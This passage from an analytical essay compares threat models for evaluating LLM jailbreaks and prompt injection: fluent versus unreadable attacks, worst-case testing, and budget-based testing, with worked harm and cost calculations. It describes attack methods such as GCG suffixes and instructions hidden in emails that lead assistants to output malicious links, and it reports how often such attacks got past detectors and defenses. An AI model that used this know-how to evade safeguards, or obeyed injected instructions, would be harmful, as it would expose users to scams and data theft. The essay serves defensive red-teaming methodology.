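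The limit on changes was also meant to keep the correct answer fixed. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that jailbreaks need no such limit, because a model should never produce certain content, whatever the prompt looks like.

Their argument is weaker for requests whose legitimacy depends on the facts, such as whether the Talos hackers owned the systems they were attacking. A fluency rule doesn't solve this either, because a true claim and a false one can use the same words.

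### Who has to be deceived

A person who types a jailbreak into a chatbot has no human reader to fool, because only the model and any filters process the prompt before the answer appears. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) say in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that such an attack does not need to be stealthy. *ForgeDAN* (2025), which presents an automated attack, includes naturalness in the attacker's goal, but its stated reason is to evade detection. That reason does not apply to a service with no detector that reacts to unnatural text.

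An investigator may still read the conversation later and could ban the account after seeing gibberish. A ban matters to a criminal who needs the account for months, but much less to someone who needs a single answer. Unnatural prompts therefore add to the attacker's risk, but the attacker can still send them.

Prompt injection can involve a human reader. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer who hides an instruction in an email, so that an assistant summarizing the victim's messages outputs a malicious link. The victim is not cooperating with the attacker and might notice something strange. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues say stricter constraints might apply to this kind of attack.

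The victim's suspicion helps only if the victim sees the text in time to stop the assistant, which depends on how people use the assistant. If the assistant processes hundreds of emails overnight, or the scammer makes the instruction invisible on the screen, nobody reads it in time. Gilmer and colleagues attached similar conditions to their voice assistant case. Someone has to be listening, and the device must not give the attack away by confirming the command aloud.

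Even with an attentive reader, the attacker needs text that looks harmless in its setting rather than text that is fluent. A clear English instruction to forward someone's bank details would be alarming, while a string of symbols might pass for a formatting error. Some of the injections that worked for Nasr and colleagues resembled routine workplace notices. Detectors missed many successful injections because the text was neither openly harmful nor clearly meant to override the user's instructions. A perplexity score can't measure how harmless a text looks, but a developer could measure it by showing people the documents and recording how many notice a problem.

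Carlini and colleagues also mention an honest user who copies an attacker's text. An attacker might post a prompt that supposedly improves résumés but also makes the chatbot reveal private details. The victim has to choose to paste it, so looking plausible matters more here than in the other two settings. But people also paste code and settings they don't understand, and a good cover story might persuade them to paste gibberish. Someone who shares a jailbreak with people who want one doesn't need to deceive anyone, and those people will put up with a prompt that looks unnatural.

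### The case for testing only realistic attacks

Testing time is limited, and most attacks that developers know about are fluent. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with simple techniques because real adversaries are more likely to try them. They choose targets by working backward from the harm a system could cause, and they leave out attacks that cannot work, such as Base64 prompts against a small model that can't read Base64. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) applies similar reasoning to defenses. It reviews documented attacks on AI systems and looks for the response that would reduce the risk with the least time and money.

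Concentrating on unreadable suffixes may also have produced defenses that are too narrow. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines six defenses that check or alter prompts, some of which assume that the attack sits at the end of the prompt or stops working when a few characters change. Neither assumption holds for a harmful request written as a story, because the request is part of the story's meaning. If a developer tests such a defense only with GCG, the test covers only the kind of attack the defense was built for.

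These sources support giving fluent attacks priority, but none of them recommends ignoring unreadable ones. Ignoring unreadable attacks assumes that attackers will keep their present habits after defenses improve, and developers can't tell whether they will from logs of simple claims that worked.

Gilmer and colleagues describe a related problem in terms of who moves first. If attackers settle on a method first, a defender can collect examples and train on them, but if the defender releases a system first, attackers can study it before choosing a method. Defenders can safely wait to train a spam filter on attacks that have already happened, because a few missed messages do little damage. Waiting for the first successful attack is much riskier if one answer could help someone make a weapon.

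A test suite of fluent prompts would also miss known weaknesses. Boreiko and colleagues note that human testers have overlooked many unnatural but very successful automated attacks. Training against persuasive paraphrases alone left some models almost as vulnerable to GCG as before, but a fluent test suite would have shown only their improved resistance to paraphrases.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* gives some support to both sides. It compares research on the six most studied kinds of attack on AI with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. Researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely have in practice, but all six threat models applied to some real systems. The survey covers AI security in general, so it can't show how common any kind of jailbreak is.

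### The case for a shared fluency limit

A fluency limit can help researchers compare attacks even if real attackers ignore it. Boreiko and colleagues point out that jailbreak papers report success rates under different combinations of fluency, running time, prompt length and number of queries. One attack may look stronger than another only because its developers allowed it more freedom. In image research, an agreed limit on how much an attack could change an image let different groups compare their results on the same terms.

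Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give a more general argument for constraints. An unconstrained attacker can usually defeat any defense, so an unconstrained test is better as a check for mistakes than as a realistic comparison. This is clearest for images, where an attacker could replace the whole picture. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that language models are different, because even unconstrained attacks on them often fail without considerable human effort. Constraints are therefore less necessary for keeping tests on text from being one-sided.

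A fluency limit works as a one-way test. Let *F* be the set of prompts that satisfy the limit, *A* the set of all prompts and *H*(*x*) the harm from the model's answer to prompt *x*. Since *F* is part of *A*,

$$\max_{x\in F}H(x)\le\max_{x\in A}H(x).$$

A model that fails on a prompt in *F* has also failed on a prompt in *A*, but resisting every prompt in *F* doesn't guarantee that it will resist prompts outside *F*. Rando and colleagues similarly describe the image limit as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness.

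The main objection also comes from the history of image research. The researchers who introduced the limit on changes meant it as a toy problem and hoped that its solutions would work more widely. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the solutions seem not to have done so. The group tested a leading defense for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that other researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to break within its limit. Changing only the background pixels, which left each digit easy to read, defeated the defense completely. Drawing a line across the image also worked, typically within about six tries and without access to the model's weights. Boreiko and colleagues themselves write that the image limit held back work on other kinds of threat model.

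Fluency is also harder to define than the size of a change to an image. The filter that Boreiko and colleagues built on English prompts can be a fair basis for comparing attacks if every research group uses it. But as a description of what attackers can send, it excludes many prompts that a Finnish speaker would write and includes some gibberish adapted to pass it.

### The case for allowing any string

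Carlini and colleagues say they are mostly not concerned with any particular attacker. They look for any input that makes a model misbehave, without trying to keep it meaningful. Similarly, an engineer might test a self-driving car in the worst possible conditions without expecting anyone to try to make it crash. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defending against real attackers and measuring worst-case behavior as separate reasons to test a model. Worst-case behavior matters most when a single failure could be disastrous, because a low average failure rate doesn't rule one out.

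A guarantee has to cover gibberish, because one working string is enough to break it. Erase-and-Check, one of the defenses in *Breaking the Assumptions*, can provide such a guarantee for short suffixes. It deletes tokens from the end of a prompt, up to a maximum of *d*, and runs a safety check on each shortened version. If the check always recognizes the plain harmful request, no suffix of *d* tokens or fewer, readable or not, can get that request through. The guarantee does not apply to an attacker who rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix, and covering every possible prompt would be far harder.

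No comparable guarantee exists for all prompts, so testers have to run attacks and see what they find. In the framework of Schwinn and colleagues, the true worst case δ* lies between the worst result that an attack has found and a limit that a mathematical proof provides:

$$\underline{\delta}\le\delta^{*}\le\overline{\delta}.$$

Proofs of this kind are hard to obtain for large language models, so researchers must rely mainly on the lower bound, which is too low when the search is weak. Carlini and colleagues showed this by using brute force to confirm that working inputs existed in their test cases, then finding that the best text attacks of the time missed them. GCG is stronger than those attacks, but its failure on a model is still weak evidence that no working string exists.

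A worst-case test should include fluent prompts, although the approach is commonly misunderstood as testing only unreadable ones. An attacker who may use any string can also use fluent ones, and so can do at least as well as an attacker who must write fluently. Gilmer and colleagues call the opposite result hardness inversion, and it means the search was incomplete. For example, GCG, which can use any string, almost never worked on the model trained with R2D2, while TAP, which writes fluent prompts, often did. GCG's success rate alone would badly understate what an unrestricted attacker could achieve against that model.

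Nasr and colleagues avoid this mistake by combining several kinds of automated search with a contest of more than 500 human participants. They consider current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded in every scenario. Their paper supports assuming very strong attackers but gives little reason to concentrate on gibberish.

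Even this approach needs some exclusions. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker has supplied. The output is harmful, but the attacker already had it, so the attack reveals no important weakness.

### The case for specifying access, budget and defenses

Another approach specifies what the attacker can see and do, without requiring prompts to be natural. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who can send prompts and read the answers but can't see the model's weights or system prompt. The attacker may use other models to prepare a prompt but sends each finished prompt to the target only once. These rules exclude running GCG directly on the target, because GCG needs gradients, but they allow an unreadable suffix generated with another model.

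Apruzzese and colleagues call for precise threat models based on costs. Schwinn and colleagues add computing effort and attack complexity to the usual description of what an attacker can do. The framework that Bullwinkel and colleagues use at Microsoft records the system, the person being imitated, the methods, the weakness and the resulting harm, but has no separate entry for naturalness.

A prompt's appearance can still affect the result under these rules. If the service has a perplexity filter, the attacker must get past it. If a person will read the text first, the test needs a human reader or a good substitute for one. If gibberish is likely to get an account banned, the attacker must budget for new accounts. An unreadable prompt can therefore be a serious threat to one product but useless against another.

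The threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows about the defense. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defense against prompt injection that runs the model a second time on a different task and compares the actions from the two runs. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge. Keeping the design secret would have lowered the success rate, but not enough to rely on.

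Limits on the attacker's budget are more controversial. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers large amounts of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computing it takes to break. In their view, a defense that fails after a day on a GPU cluster doesn't provide the kind of security cryptography does. A developer can meet this objection by reporting how often attacks succeed at several budgets, including one far above what most criminals would use. Developers need to revise those budgets regularly because AI agents are making attacks easier to develop. *Claudini* argues that any test of a defense should at least include automated attacks tailored to it.

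A detailed threat model also makes results harder to compare. Two companies with different filters, query limits and rules for banning accounts will test against different attackers. This matters more to a researcher comparing two attacks than to a company deciding whether to release a product. Rando and colleagues recommend that papers state whether they are studying real security or trying to advance scientific understanding. A fluency limit is easier to justify in scientific work, while a product test needs the product's actual defenses and users.

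### A numerical example

The most common attacks may not be the most important. Suppose a service receives 1,000 jailbreak attempts. A successful attempt does one unit of harm if it used a simple claim or an attacker model, and 100 units if it used optimization.

| Method | Attempts | Success rate | Expected successes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 950 | 10% | 95 | 95 |
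| Attacker models | 45 | 30% | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Optimization | 5 | 80% | 4 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 11.25% | 112.5 | 508.5 |

Optimization accounts for less than 4% of the expected successes but about 79% of the expected harm. Its share of the harm would be less than 4% if every success did the same damage, and half if each optimized success did about 27 times as much damage as each success by other means.

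Gibberish prompts could plausibly do more harm than fluent ones, because someone who goes to the trouble of optimization may want closely guarded company information that easier methods failed to get. But the extra harm would come from what that person wants rather than how the prompt looks. An equally dangerous person might spend weeks writing fluent prompts, in which case a few fluent attacks would account for most of the harm. Optimization can also produce readable text, so the harm from optimized prompts doesn't necessarily come from gibberish.

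### Test suites, reported results and spending

The four positions would lead a developer to make different choices.

| Position | Test suite | Reported result | Spending on defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test realistic fluent attacks | Pretexts, persuasion and conversations seen in use | Success rate against common methods | Reduce the most common successful attacks |
| Require fluency for comparison | Attacks adapted to one shared limit | Success rate within that limit | No direct guidance for a particular product |
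| Allow any string | Every strong method, readable or not | Highest success rate found, or a proven limit | Prevent the harmful answer however the prompt reads |
| Specify access, budget and defenses | Attacks that the stated attacker could carry out | Success rate for each budget and level of access | Reduce the most expected harm for the money |

A test suite that copied the frequencies in the example would contain five optimized prompts out of 1,000, too few to measure their success rate well. If every test costs the same, the most precise estimate of total harm comes from giving each method a number of tests proportional to

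$$N h\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where *N* is the number of real attempts, *h* the harm from one success and *p* the success rate. With the numbers above, 1,000 tests would divide into about 560 simple claims, 40 prompts from attacker models and 400 optimized prompts. If all successes were equally harmful, only about seven tests would go to optimization. The right mixture therefore depends heavily on a harm estimate that nobody can make precisely, which is a reason to keep a substantial number of tests for rare methods.

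A single overall success rate can hide an important change. If a new defense halved the success rate of optimization, the overall rate in the example would fall only from 11.25% to 11.05%, although the expected harm would fall by 39%. Reporting each method's success rate separately reveals such changes and lets readers apply their own estimates of frequency and harm. A worst-case claim also requires the share of requests on which at least one method succeeded.

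Decisions about spending on defenses depend on the same estimates. Halving the success rate of simple claims would prevent 47.5 units of harm, and halving that of optimization would prevent 200. If both improvements cost the same, the second is the better investment as long as one optimized success does more than about 24 times the damage of a simple one. The benefit is smaller if attackers switch methods. Suppose a defense blocks optimization completely, but the five attackers turn to attacker models and succeed 30% of the time. They still cause 150 units of harm, so the defense prevents 250 units instead of 400.

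A defense can also make a system worse for everyone else. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one image defense improved accuracy under attack but made more mistakes on ordinary images. If a defense loses *a* percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *b* under attack, it reduces the total number of mistakes only when the share of inputs that are attacks exceeds

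$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The threshold for that defense was 7.1%. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, argues that developers should base this trade-off on estimates of real conditions, since attackers are present only some of the time.

For jailbreaks, the calculation must also include how bad each mistake is. In the earlier example, a fluency filter blocked about 1,000 innocent prompts to stop ten unreadable attacks. If eight of those ten would have succeeded, the filter is worth using when one harmful answer is at least 125 times as bad as one needless block. If attackers adapt and the filter then reduces their success rate only from 80% to 76%, it prevents an average of 0.4 harmful answers per ten attacks, and the threshold rises to 2,500. The filter may still be worth using against people who copy old suffixes, but the case for it is much weaker against people who adapt.

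Detectors that examine a prompt's content don't stop all fluent attacks. An automated search by Nasr and colleagues got past three prompt-injection detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. The researchers still recommend detectors as one part of a defense because detectors are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. If an assistant handles email or payments, its developer could also require the user's approval before any transfer of money. That protection works the same way whether the hidden instruction is gibberish or a polite request, as long as the approval screen shows the real recipient and amount.
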